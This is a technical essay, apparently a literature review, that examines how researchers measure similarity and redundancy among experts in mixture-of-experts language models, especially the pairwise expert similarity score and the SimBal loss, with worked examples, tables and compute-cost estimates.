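| Mean, $C(x)$ | 0.227 | 0.467 |

The PES over these two tokens is $(0.227 + 0.467)/2 = 0.347$. Expert 3's longer output for the first token doesn't affect the score. Negative cosines lower the score because they offset positive ones.

PES is 1 if all the experts' outputs point the same way. It cannot fall to −1 with three or more experts, because three vectors cannot all be opposite to one another. After rescaling each output to length 1, the squared length of their sum is $N + N(N-1)\,C(x)$. This cannot be negative, so $C(x)$ is at least $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.5 for three experts and −0.032 for 32. In a layer with many experts, a score of zero is therefore close to the lowest possible.

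### Why load balancing might make experts alike

Omi and colleagues argue that, under the load-balancing loss, many experts have nearly the same score for a given token, so a small change in the token's vector can change which experts the router picks. If four experts score 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, a shift of 0.02 can reorder them. If they score 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first expert still ranks first after the same shift. Token vectors change fastest early in training, so the router sends similar tokens to many experts, and each of those experts learns to process them.

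One step in this argument is uncertain, because the loss acts on each expert's average score over a batch and so doesn't require near-ties for individual tokens. A router could score one expert well above the rest for every token and still spread the tokens evenly across experts. Omi and colleagues do not count how often tokens switch experts. They infer the switching from the growth in output similarity, which the switching is supposed to explain.

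### SimBal

Their alternative, SimBal, replaces the load-balancing loss with a term that depends only on the router's weights. Let $R$ be the matrix whose columns are the router's vectors $e_1, \dots, e_N$, one for each expert. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \lVert R^\top R - I \rVert_1$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Row $i$, column $j$ of $R^\top R$ contains the dot product $e_i \cdot e_j$, and the loss adds up the absolute differences from $I$. It is zero when every router vector has length 1 and all of them are at right angles. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ both have length 1, but their dot product is 0.6. This appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 1.2. Turning the second vector to $(0, 1)$ brings the loss to zero.

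The idea is that an orthogonal matrix preserves dot products, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores and go to the same experts. This is strictly true only of a square matrix, and the router in the larger of Omi and colleagues' two models has 1,536 rows and 32 columns. It therefore preserves only the part of a token's vector that lies in 32 of 1,536 dimensions. For example, a router with the vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ gives the tokens $(1, 1, 5)$ and $(1, 1, -5)$ identical scores, although the cosine between them is −0.85. SimBal stops the router from distorting the part of the token that it uses, but the prediction loss still determines which part that is.

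SimBal balances the load without counting tokens, probably in part because fixing the length of the router vectors stops an expert from gaining ever higher scores as its vector grows. On 77 million validation tokens, the SimBal models used every expert, whereas models trained without balancing collapsed to a smaller set. Within a single sequence of text, the larger SimBal model used 99.1 per cent of its experts on average. Both checks are lenient, because an expert counts as used even if it processes only one token.

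*Function Over Form* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a loss that resembles SimBal but leaves the lengths of the router vectors free, penalising only the squared cosine between them. The experts' outputs were very dissimilar, but the load was severely skewed, much more than with SimBal, and the model had the highest perplexity of the six trained at that size. The paper measured similarity by centred kernel alignment, which compares how each of two experts arranges a set of tokens relative to one another, not the directions of the experts' outputs. SimBal's constraint on length may explain why it kept all its experts in use, but neither paper compares the two losses directly.

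### Similarity and perplexity with and without SimBal

Omi and colleagues trained models of two sizes, with 32 experts per layer and 4 active per token. The smaller has 627 million parameters and trained on 19.9 billion tokens, and the larger has 3.14 billion parameters and trained on 78.6 billion. They calculated PES on 4 million randomly sampled tokens and reported the lowest value among each model's layers.

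| Model | Balancing | Minimum PES | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 627 million | Load-balancing loss | 0.0255 | 14.086 |
| 627 million | SimBal | 0.0044 | 13.685 |
| 3.14 billion | Load-balancing loss | 0.0241 | 8.517 |
| 3.14 billion | SimBal | 0.0028 | 8.304 |

SimBal's minimum PES is about a sixth of the other method's in the smaller model and about a ninth in the larger. Its improvements in perplexity are equivalent to reductions in loss of 0.029 and 0.025 respectively. SimBal also reached the other method's final loss with about 36 per cent fewer training tokens, for example 50 billion instead of 78.6 billion. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gain from having experts at all. Dense models with the same number of active parameters had perplexities of 19.468 and 10.047.

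All four PES values are close to zero. A cosine of 0.0255 corresponds to an angle of 88.5 degrees, and a cosine of 0.0044 to 89.7 degrees. The ratio between the scores is large, but in both cases the average pair of outputs is almost at right angles.

Omi and colleagues used the minimum over layers because PES sometimes jumped in a single layer, especially with the rival load-balancing loss, and they saw no comparable dips. This probably makes their comparison conservative, since an average would have included the jumps and made the rival method look worse. But the minimum describes only the layer with the most diverse outputs. A model with a PES of 0.01 in one layer and 0.3 in the other eleven would get a better score than a model with 0.02 in every layer. A median would also have reduced the influence of the jumps, while still describing a typical layer.

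They also tracked PES during training. With the load-balancing loss, similarity grew fastest early on, when token vectors were changing most, and kept rising for most of the run. With SimBal, the rate of change was very close to zero for most of training. This timing fits their account of why experts become redundant, but it would also fit other accounts in which experts learn common patterns first, because PES doesn't measure which tokens each expert had received.

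The strength of the SimBal loss made little difference in the smaller model:

| Coefficient | Minimum PES | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0045 | 13.716 |
| 0.1 | 0.0044 | 13.685 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 13.687 |

All three settings beat the load-balancing loss on both measures, but among the three there is no clear link between PES and perplexity. The model with the highest PES has almost the best perplexity.

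Another result in the same paper makes it doubtful that orthogonality caused most of the improvement. Omi and colleagues also trained the smaller model with the bias method of load balancing and no orthogonality loss, and it reached a perplexity of 13.708. Compared with the load-balancing loss, SimBal lowered perplexity by 0.401 and the bias method alone lowered it by 0.378. Adding the load-balancing loss to the bias method raised perplexity to 14.154. The main benefit therefore seems to come from dropping the load-balancing loss, whatever replaces it. A practical drawback of the bias method was that the model used only about half of its experts in an average sequence. The paper gives no PES for these models, so it is unclear whether SimBal makes outputs more diverse or the load-balancing loss makes them more alike.

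Omi and colleagues did no expert-dropping tests, which they considered too coarse and too computationally demanding. Their evidence that SimBal reduces redundancy is therefore the PES result, supported indirectly by the lower perplexity.

### Selected experts and the rest

Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, had already compared the outputs of all the experts in a layer. They studied three open models: Mixtral and Grok-1, which each use 2 of 8 experts per token, and a DeepSeekMoE model that uses 6 of 64 routed experts plus 2 shared ones. They first ran a text through the model normally and stored each layer's output. They then fed the stored vectors back into each layer with every expert switched on. Using stored vectors kept the extra experts from altering the input to later layers.

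Heat maps of the results have one cell for each pair of experts, showing which pairs were alike. In Mixtral, the two selected experts tended to have more similar outputs than the unselected ones. This happened much less often in DeepSeekMoE. In Grok-1, the experts' outputs were similar for all the plotted tokens, whether or not the router had selected those experts.

Lo and colleagues suggest that the output vectors of selected experts may be more alike because they are longer. In Mixtral, the router usually picks the two experts with the longest outputs. But length alone can't be the cause, because cosine similarity ignores length. More plausibly, both selected experts have trained on tokens like the current one and learned to change them in a similar, useful way. The unselected experts have had less of this training, so their outputs may point in almost any direction.

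PES can easily miss similarity between experts that are selected together. A layer with 32 experts, 4 of them active, has 496 pairs for each token, but both experts are active in only 6 of those pairs. If those 6 pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the rest had 0, the average over all pairs would be only 0.006.

Other measures use only pairs of experts that the router picks for the same token. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) averages the absolute values of the cosine similarities between their outputs, so opposite outputs count as similar. Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, averages the squares of the cosine similarities. If the router in the three-expert example had picked experts 1 and 2 for the first token, the absolute measure would be 0.96 and the squared measure 0.92. PES averages over all three pairs and gives 0.227.

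Kim measured a squared overlap of 0.57, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.76, in a model with 130 million parameters that uses 2 of 8 experts. This is far above the values Omi and colleagues found. The choice of pairs could account for much of the gap, but the models also differ in size, number of experts and training data.

### Outputs, weights and router vectors

Papers also use names like "expert similarity" for comparisons that don't involve outputs, such as comparisons of the experts' weights. The usual method is to write out each expert's weight matrix as one long vector and take the cosine or correlation between the vectors. This requires no text, but the result depends on the order of each expert's hidden neurons. Rearranging them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the expert's output unchanged but can make its weights look completely different.

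Lo and colleagues checked for this by matching the neurons of each pair of experts before comparing them. The similarities in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1 rose substantially but remained around 0.01, so neuron order does not explain why the experts' weights look so different. Without this matching, the results for the three models were as follows.

| Model | Similarity of weights | Similarity of outputs |
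|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 | Lower in deep layers, but often above 0.8 in the last two |
| DeepSeekMoE | Near zero | Mostly near zero, but much higher in the last layer |
| Grok-1 | Near zero | High |

*PuzzleMoE* (2025) reports a similar contrast in weights, with an average correlation of 0.26 in Mixtral and 0.0006 in a DeepSeekMoE model. Lo and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers made its experts from copies of an existing dense network, which would explain why the experts' weights are still alike. They also conclude that weight similarity partly reflects average output similarity, because the heat maps for the two have similar patterns in Mixtral, but Grok-1 is a clear exception.

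Kim explains how experts with orthogonal weights can produce similar outputs. Consider two matrices, leaving out the nonlinear function:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose two experts have the weight matrices $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$. Flattened into vectors, these are $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 0, -1)$, which are orthogonal. But both matrices map the input $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, so their outputs have a cosine similarity of 1, while they map $(0, 1)$ to opposite vectors. If most real tokens are close to the first input, the two experts will behave almost identically despite their orthogonal weights.

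In Kim's model, the squared overlap was about 0.0005 for weights and 0.57 for outputs. Kim also trained the model with seven strengths of a loss meant to make the weights orthogonal, and found no significant correlation between weight overlap and output overlap ($r = -0.293$, $p = 0.523$). Seven settings of one small model are too few to rule out a relationship, so the thousandfold gap between the two overlaps is better evidence that weight similarity is a poor substitute for output similarity.

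The other kind of comparison uses the router's vectors. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) averages the absolute cosine between them and treats a low value as a sign of specialisation. *GatePro* (2025) uses the same calculation to measure expert diversity. But router vectors reflect only which tokens the experts receive, so two identical experts could have a router similarity of 0 and an output similarity of 1. In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider distances between router vectors uninformative in ordinary models because nothing in training ties these vectors to the experts' abilities.

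Router similarity would be an especially poor test of SimBal because SimBal directly pushes that similarity towards zero. PES is a fairer test because SimBal's loss does not act on the experts' outputs.

Some papers don't make clear which vectors they compare. *FineRMoE* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of experts in each layer and cites its design's low score as evidence of specialisation, but doesn't specify whether it compared outputs or weights. In a model like Grok-1, those two comparisons would lead to opposite conclusions.

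## What does a low similarity score leave undecided?

A PES near zero means that the cosines between the experts' outputs average close to zero. Omi and colleagues interpret this as diversity, but very different layers can have the same average, including layers in which half of the experts are superfluous.

### The score as the length of a sum

The lower limit on PES came from the sum of a layer's outputs for one token, each rescaled to length 1. If $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the rescaled outputs, the squared length of their sum is $N + N(N-1)\,C(x)$, because each vector's dot product with itself is 1 and the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, each counted twice, have a mean dot product of $C(x)$. Solving for $C(x)$ gives the score for one token:

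$$C(x) = \frac{\lVert \sum_i u_i \rVert^2 - N}{N(N-1)}$$

The identity follows from Omi and colleagues' definition but does not appear in their paper. The 32-expert layers in the examples below are hypothetical.

The earlier example with three experts can serve as a check. For the first token, the rescaled outputs are $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Their sum is $(0.6, 2.0)$, which has squared length 4.36, and $(4.36 - 3)/6 = 0.227$, as before.

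The score depends only on the length of the sum of the experts' outputs, so different arrangements of outputs get the same score if their sums are equally long. With 32 experts, the sum has a length of 5.7 if all the outputs are at right angles to each other and 32 if they are identical. The published scores of 0.0255 without SimBal and 0.0044 with it correspond to typical lengths of 7.6 and 6.0.

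### Five layers with misleading scores

Suppose the 32 experts form sixteen pairs of exact copies, and outputs from different pairs are at right angles. Of the 496 possible pairings of experts, 16 have a cosine of 1 and the rest have a cosine of 0, so the score is $16/496 = 0.032$. This is not far above the scores of about 0.025 that Omi and colleagues measured with the load-balancing loss. Yet one could delete one expert from each pair of copies, add its gate value to its copy's, and leave every prediction unchanged.

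Twins are even harder to detect in larger layers. If every expert has one, the score is $1/(N-1)$, which would be 0.0026 for the 384 routed experts of the largest DeepSeek-V4 model. That is lower than any score SimBal achieved with 32 experts. In a 32-expert layer, a score of 0.0255 could mean that every pair of experts overlaps very slightly, or that about 13 pairs are exact twins and the others don't overlap at all. The layer could lose about 13 experts in the second case, but almost none of its capacity would be redundant in the first.

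A layer can get the lowest possible score even when most of its experts are copies. If sixteen experts output $v$ and sixteen output $-v$, the outputs sum to zero and the score is −0.032. The layer needs one expert of each kind, because neither can replace the other, but the other thirty are copies. Marbut, McKinney-Bock and Wheeler (2022), in *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces*, found the same weakness in average cosine similarity as a measure of how widely data points spread. They generated 25,000 points in 100 dimensions, grouped into clusters placed symmetrically around the origin. The average cosine was 0.0007, the same as for points that filled a sphere evenly.

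Untrained experts also score near zero if each starts from its own random weights, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in magnitude in $D$ dimensions, or 0.036 and 0.026 at the widths of the two models that Omi and colleagues trained. Positive and negative values cancel, so the mean over 496 pairs would usually fall within about 0.003 of zero for a single token and even closer over a batch. An untrained layer would therefore score at least as well as their best trained model, so a low score alone isn't evidence that the experts have learned anything.

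Experts can also encode the same information in different output directions. For example, 32 experts could each compute the same 48 numbers from a token but write them into separate blocks of a 1,536-dimensional output, leaving the rest at zero. The cosine similarity between any two experts' outputs would be zero, although each output is a fixed rotation of the others and carries the same information. The kernel-alignment measure in *Meta Expert* (2026) ignores rotation and would treat these experts as identical. Neither result fully describes them. The experts share all their knowledge, which is redundancy as Dai and colleagues define it, but later layers may use each block differently, in which case one expert could not simply replace another.

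The last example errs in the other direction, because a high score can come from experts that differ. Let each output be the sum of two parts: a vector of length 1 at right angles to every other expert's, and a constant vector of length $a$ that all the experts share, at right angles to everything else. The dot product of any two outputs is $a^2$ and each has a length of $\sqrt{1 + a^2}$, so every pair has the cosine

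$$\frac{a^2}{1 + a^2}.$$

If the constant is as long as the part that varies, the score is 0.5. A constant 16 per cent as long gives 0.025, roughly the score with the load-balancing loss, and one 7 per cent as long gives approximately SimBal's score. A small difference in a shared constant could therefore produce the whole gap between the two methods. Such a constant would be harmless, because in a layer whose gate values add up to 1, it would add the same vector to the residual stream whichever experts the router picked.

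Shared offsets are common in language models. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the mean of GPT-2's token vectors has entries ranging from −32 to 198. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) explains that average cosine similarity approaches 1 when the mean is far from the origin and is 0 when the mean is zero, whatever the shape of the data. Both papers study token vectors, but the same arithmetic applies to the outputs of experts.

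### Size, weight and use

Because cosine similarity ignores output size and gate values, PES can be low even when much of what the layer adds to the residual stream is duplicated. Suppose the router picks four experts with gate values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first two have identical outputs. If the outputs of all other pairs of experts in the layer are at right angles, the score is only $1/496$, or 0.002, even though the two identical experts receive nine tenths of the gate weight.

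PES also takes no account of whether two experts ever work together. The share of pairs that are co-active on a given token is

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The share of expert pairs active together on a given token is 1.2 per cent with 4 of 32 experts active (6 of 496 pairs), 3.6 per cent in Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, and 0.02 per cent in the largest DeepSeek-V4 model, which uses 6 of 384. As routing gets sparser, the average similarity across all pairs becomes less informative about the outputs that the model adds together.

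In 378 of the 496 pairs, or 76 per cent, the router picked neither expert. Most of the score therefore comes from experts processing tokens that the router sent to other experts. Because they were not trained on such tokens, their outputs may be almost as unrelated as those of untrained experts, which would pull the average towards zero. Two experts could agree closely on the tokens that both are good at and still appear unrelated. Lo and colleagues saw greater similarity between selected experts in Mixtral, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

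### What a matched comparison can establish

Omi and colleagues use PES to compare models rather than to judge a single model, and this is the best defence of the measure. At each size, their two models have the same number of experts, width, data and training length. Random vectors would score the same in both, so chance alignment doesn't explain the gap between the models' scores. The gap shows that the experts trained with the load-balancing loss share more of a common direction, at least in each model's most diverse layer.

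Some of the hypothetical layers are also implausible, because there is no obvious reason for training to split the experts into two opposing groups or to make each write the same result in a separate block. A rise in PES during training is also informative. If the experts start from independent random weights and their outputs become more aligned, they must have acquired something in common.

Such comparisons work only if the models are at the same stage of training. The score starts near zero and tends to rise during training, so a model that stopped early could look more diverse than a better one. The models must also have the same number of experts, because a given proportion of twins adds less to the score in a larger layer.

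Even a well-matched comparison does not show what the experts have in common. It could be a constant offset, a computation they all perform, or a few pairs of near-copies. Only the last two are the kind of redundancy that wastes parameters. The offset is probably the most serious alternative to redundancy, because even a small one would be enough to produce the result and PES does not remove it.

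### Measuring against chance

A random baseline shows how much similarity to expect between unrelated experts. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used one to check that the experts in ZAYA1-8B had not collapsed into near-copies. The model, made by the AI company Zyphra, has 16 experts per layer and uses one for each token. Their method compares weights, not outputs, but it avoids a common problem with comparing weights because reordering an expert's hidden neurons does not affect the result.

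For each expert's first weight matrix, they found the 128 input directions to which the matrix responds most strongly. These directions span a subspace, a flat region through the origin such as a line or a plane. They did the same for the directions into which the expert's last matrix writes most strongly. If $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ hold the directions for two experts as perpendicular columns of length 1, the overlap is

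$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{d} \lVert Q_i^\top Q_j \rVert_F^2$$

where $d$ is the number of directions and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. For random subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space it averages $d/D$, which in the models they tested is $128/2{,}048 = 0.0625$.

An overlap score needs to be compared with a chance baseline. For example, the floor of a room and one of its walls share one direction out of two, so their overlap is 0.5. Two random planes in three dimensions have an average overlap of 2/3, so the floor and the wall are less alike than chance would predict.

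Washbourne and colleagues averaged the overlap over all pairs of experts within each layer and then divided it by the random value:

| Model | Experts per layer | Input overlap | Ratio to random | Output overlap | Ratio to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-8B | 16 | 0.090 | 1.45 | 0.099 | 1.58 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 32 | 0.133 | 2.12 | 0.117 | 1.88 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 0.103 | 1.65 | 0.087 | 1.40 |
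| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 0.092 | 1.48 | 0.085 | 1.36 |

In all four models, the experts overlap more than random ones would, but not dramatically. Washbourne and colleagues conclude only that ZAYA1-8B shows no obvious sign of collapse. That caution is appropriate because the 128 directions account for 18 to 39 per cent of the matrices' total squared weight, depending on the model and the matrix. The test also cannot detect experts like those in Grok-1, which have different weights but similar outputs.

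Experts can evidently respond to the same features of a token without being redundant. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found overlapping input subspaces in six architectures, but adding lower-ranked experts to a fixed route still reduced next-token loss in 24 of 39 tests. The other 15 were inconclusive.

Chance levels also affect how to interpret Kim's results. The squared overlap is 0.0005 between weights and 0.57 between outputs, but the weight vectors have about a million entries and the output vectors only 512. For random vectors, the expected squared cosine is one divided by the number of entries, so the weights overlap about 570 times as much as chance predicts and the outputs about 290 times. The weights are still almost at right angles, but the thousandfold gap between 0.0005 and 0.57 partly reflects the difference in dimensions.

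### The spread behind the average

A histogram of all the pairs would show the sixteen sets of twins, with 480 pairs at zero and 16 at one. Even a standard deviation helps. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Washbourne and colleagues measured input overlaps with an average of 0.092 and a standard deviation of 0.033. If every expert in the model had an exact twin and the other pairs were random, the average would be only 0.070. That is below the measured average, so the average alone could not rule this out. But the standard deviation would be about 0.083, well above the measured value.

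Squaring the cosines before averaging them, as Kim does, stops opposite outputs from cancelling. If $q$ is the mean squared cosine over all pairs, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,q}$$

estimates how many separate directions the outputs occupy. It equals $N$ when all the outputs are at right angles and 1 when they all lie on one line. The five hypothetical layers come out as follows, with the shared constant in the last one as long as the part that varies.

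| Layer of 32 experts | PES | Mean squared cosine | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen pairs of twins | 0.032 | 0.032 | 16 |
| Sixteen copies each of $v$ and $-v$ | −0.032 | 1 | 1 |
| Random outputs in 1,536 dimensions | about 0 | 0.0007 | 31.4 |
| The same result in 32 separate blocks | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Orthogonal outputs plus a shared constant | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.7 |

Counting the directions that the experts' outputs span reveals pairs of experts whose outputs are identical or opposite. It doesn't detect experts whose outputs are rotated copies of each other, and it still gives untrained experts an excellent score. A constant shared by the experts' outputs also still makes different experts look alike.

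Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, applied a related idea to trained models to decide which experts to delete. They ran every expert on a set of sample texts and calculated its mean output. They then measured how many directions these means effectively span, using two formulas that weigh the strongest directions differently. As a third measure, they counted the distinct groups that the experts' output distributions form. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 64 routed experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128, none of the three measures exceeded about 65 per cent of the number of experts in any layer.

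This looks like considerable redundancy, but a random baseline would make it easier to judge. The stable rank divides the total squared length of the mean outputs by the amount that lies along the strongest direction. For 128 random vectors of equal length in 2,048 dimensions, random-matrix theory puts the stable rank at about 82, or 64 per cent of the number of experts, even with no redundancy. The entropy effective rank would be about 97 per cent for the same vectors, so a low value of this measure is stronger evidence of redundancy. But unequal lengths can also lower it. Two outputs at right angles with lengths of 10 and 1 count as only 1.06 directions, because the longer one dominates. Wang and colleagues apply both measures to mean outputs, so a constant offset affects the result, while differences that appear only on particular tokens are averaged out.

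### Pairs that work together

Restricting the comparison to co-active pairs, as Kim does, excludes the outputs of experts that the router did not pick. The layer adds together the outputs of the remaining pairs, and both experts in each pair have trained on tokens of that kind. But the restriction misses identical experts that the router never selects together, such as one for French and one for German. A model such as ZAYA1-8B, which uses one expert per token, has no co-active pairs to measure.

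How often two experts are active together is a poor guide to whether they are alike. *OLMoE* (2024) measures how often one expert is active when another is. It finds few strong links within a layer and suggests that there may be little redundancy. *BuddyMoE* (2025) finds that some pairs in a 64-expert model are active together far more often than others, and infers that those experts have similar functions. But a router might equally select two experts together because each supplies something the other lacks. Distinguishing these possibilities also requires comparing the experts' outputs.

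Comparing every pair of experts can still miss redundancy in their combined output. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* reports merged models in which the layer's combined output kept almost the same direction, even though the experts that entered the routed set had outputs almost at right angles to those of the experts that left it.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the similarity between the layer's outputs. If a layer adds eight outputs of equal length and weight, all at right angles, replacing one gives a new sum whose cosine with the old one is 7/8, or 0.875. The random alternatives in that study, which kept the experts common to both routes, reached average cosines of 0.75 to 0.86. The real routes scored higher, but not necessarily because the new experts imitated the old ones. The random alternatives had the same gate values in a shuffled order, so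 a new expert could receive the largest weight. The two real routes probably agreed on the most heavily weighted experts and differed mainly in minor ones. If so, the swap changes the layer's output little because the swapped experts contribute little, and their low pairwise similarity is compatible with their having quite different skills.

### Removing the shared offset

Centring, or subtracting an average from the outputs before comparing them, can show how much of a score comes from a constant offset, but the result depends on which average is used. Subtracting the mean of all 32 outputs for each token makes the remaining vectors sum to zero. If their lengths are similar, the identity then gives a score of about −0.032 for almost any layer, including the one made up of twins. Rudman and colleagues warn of the same effect in token vectors.

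The safer method is to calculate each expert's mean output over a large batch of tokens and subtract it from that expert's outputs. This removes anything the expert adds regardless of the token. Identical experts still have a cosine of 1, and experts that perform the same token-dependent computation still look alike. Applying this method to the models that Omi and colleagues trained would separate the two main explanations of their result. If the gap between the load-balancing loss and SimBal disappeared, the difference was probably a constant offset. If the gap remained, the experts trained with the load-balancing loss did respond to tokens in more similar ways.

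## Which measurement costs more, and how steady is it?

Omi and colleagues presented PES partly as a way to save computation, calling it "lightweight and scalable" and rejecting expert-dropping tests for their "prohibitive computational costs when comprehensively evaluating many experts". That objection holds for a test that removes every expert in turn, but the masking test in *DeepSeekMoE* takes about as much computation as PES, and less in the sparsest current models.

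### The price of running every expert

PES takes one pass through the text with every expert switched on. Omi and colleagues estimate that this needs 3.6 to 4.9 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary pass. The arithmetic in a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses, so the multiplier is the total parameter count divided by the active count. Input embeddings count towards neither, because the model looks up a token's embedding instead of multiplying by the whole table. The paper doesn't show the division, but its parameter counts (in millions) give both figures:

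$$\frac{627 - 77}{230 - 77} = 3.6, \qquad \frac{3{,}140 - 154}{761 - 154} = 4.9$$

Since the router picks 4 of 32 experts, one might expect a multiplier of 8. It is lower because both kinds of pass use the same attention modules and the same output layer, which converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. In the smaller model, these account for about 96 million of the 153 million active parameters. If every token uses $A$ parameters outside the routed experts, and the routed experts hold $E$ parameters in total, the multiplier is

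$$\frac{A + E}{A + EK/N},$$

which approaches $N/K$ as the experts take up more of the model.

A dense model trained by Dai and colleagues gives a similar figure. It runs as many expert parameters on every token as DeepSeekMoE has in total, and it needs 24.6 trillion operations per 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeekMoE needs 4.3 trillion. PES on DeepSeekMoE would therefore take about as much computation as 5.7 ordinary passes.

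Sparser routing raises the multiplier. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) lists parameter counts for three mid-sized open models. Kimi and *DeepSeek-V4* list them for two very large models.

| Model | Active / routed experts | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 / 32 | 20.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
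| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 15.7 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 30.5 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 / 896 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 |
| Largest DeepSeek-V4 | 6 / 384 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 |

These ratios are approximate because developers don't all count embeddings the same way. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives exact counts for a model with 31.75 billion parameters that uses 6 of 128 routed experts. The model's ratio is 8.5 with input embeddings and 9.4 without them.

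Comparing the outputs adds little computation. If each expert has three weight matrices and a hidden width of $h$, taking one dot product for every pair of $N$ experts takes $(N-1)/(6h)$ as much computation as running the experts. That is 0.3 per cent in the larger of Omi and colleagues' models and 5 per cent in Kimi K3. Computing PES from the length of the summed unit vectors avoids the pairwise dot products, and the program needs to store only a running sum, not 896 separate outputs. If it also keeps the unit vectors $u_j$, the same sum gives each expert's mean similarity to the others, which for expert $i$ is $(u_i \cdot \sum_j u_j - 1)/(N-1)$.

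### Five passes or five thousand

A masking pass takes as much compute as an ordinary pass, so a curve with four masking ratios takes five passes, including one without masking for the baseline. PES takes the equivalent of 4.9 passes in the larger of Omi and colleagues' models, so the two methods need about the same compute there. In Kimi K3, the curve would still take five passes, while PES would take the equivalent of about 27.

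Getting results for individual experts takes many more passes. The larger model has 12 layers of 32 experts, so removing each expert in turn takes 384 passes, and removing each pair within a layer takes $12 \times 496 = 5{,}952$. Omi and colleagues contrast PES with "hundreds of evaluation passes", which fits removing experts one at a time. They also mention testing each combination of dropped experts, and a single layer of 32 has about 4.3 billion combinations. Kimi K3 has 92 mixture-of-experts layers, and removing its routed experts one at a time would take 82,432 passes.

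A researcher can avoid some of this work by storing each layer's input. Removing an expert at layer 9 doesn't change the outputs of the first eight layers, so the pass can start at layer 9. Over 12 layers, this cuts the 384 passes to the equivalent of about 208 full ones.

The amount of text affects compute as much as the number of passes does. Omi and colleagues calculated PES on 4 million tokens but described ablation as requiring the full validation set, which has 77 million. With those amounts of text, a five-pass masking curve processes 385 million tokens, while PES takes compute equivalent to processing about 20 million, so masking appears to need about 20 times as much compute. If both methods used the same 4 million tokens, each would take the equivalent of processing about 20 million.

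Even exhaustive ablation is more practical on the smaller sample. For comparison, training takes about three times as much compute per token as a forward pass, because it also computes gradients, and the larger model trained on 78.6 billion tokens.

| Ablation in the larger model | Share of training cost, 4 million tokens | Share of training cost, 77 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert singly | 0.7% | 13% |
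| Each pair within a layer | 10% | 194% |

The pairwise test on the full validation set can reasonably be called "prohibitive", since it would take nearly twice as much compute as training the model. The word also fits repeated tests during training. At 20 checkpoints, removing experts one at a time would take about 13 per cent of the training compute even on the smaller sample, whereas PES would take less than 0.2 per cent.

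### How many tokens are enough?

PES probably needs far fewer than 4 million tokens. With 32 experts, each token's score must lie between −0.032 and 1. The published mean score for the smaller model with the load-balancing loss is 0.0255, and scores with that mean and those limits have a standard deviation of at most 0.24. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the mean (the typical error from the choice of sample) is therefore at most 0.0024, compared with a gap of 0.021 between that model and its SimBal counterpart. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real error would be larger, but 4 million tokens leaves a wide margin.

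Loss has no upper limit, so a few tokens can dominate the average. If masking cuts the probability of the correct next token from 0.5 to one in a million, that token alone adds 13.1 to the total loss. *From Observation to Intervention* reports that removing seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE's last layer raised the mean loss by 0.431 but the median by less than 0.02.

The same paper shows how imprecise small samples can be. It tested whether four routing statistics predict which expert's removal does more harm, using 200 token positions for each combination of statistic and layer. It measured effects by Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Every estimated effect was below 0.23, and the 95 per cent intervals extended about 0.14 either side of the estimate. Halving their width would take four times as many positions.

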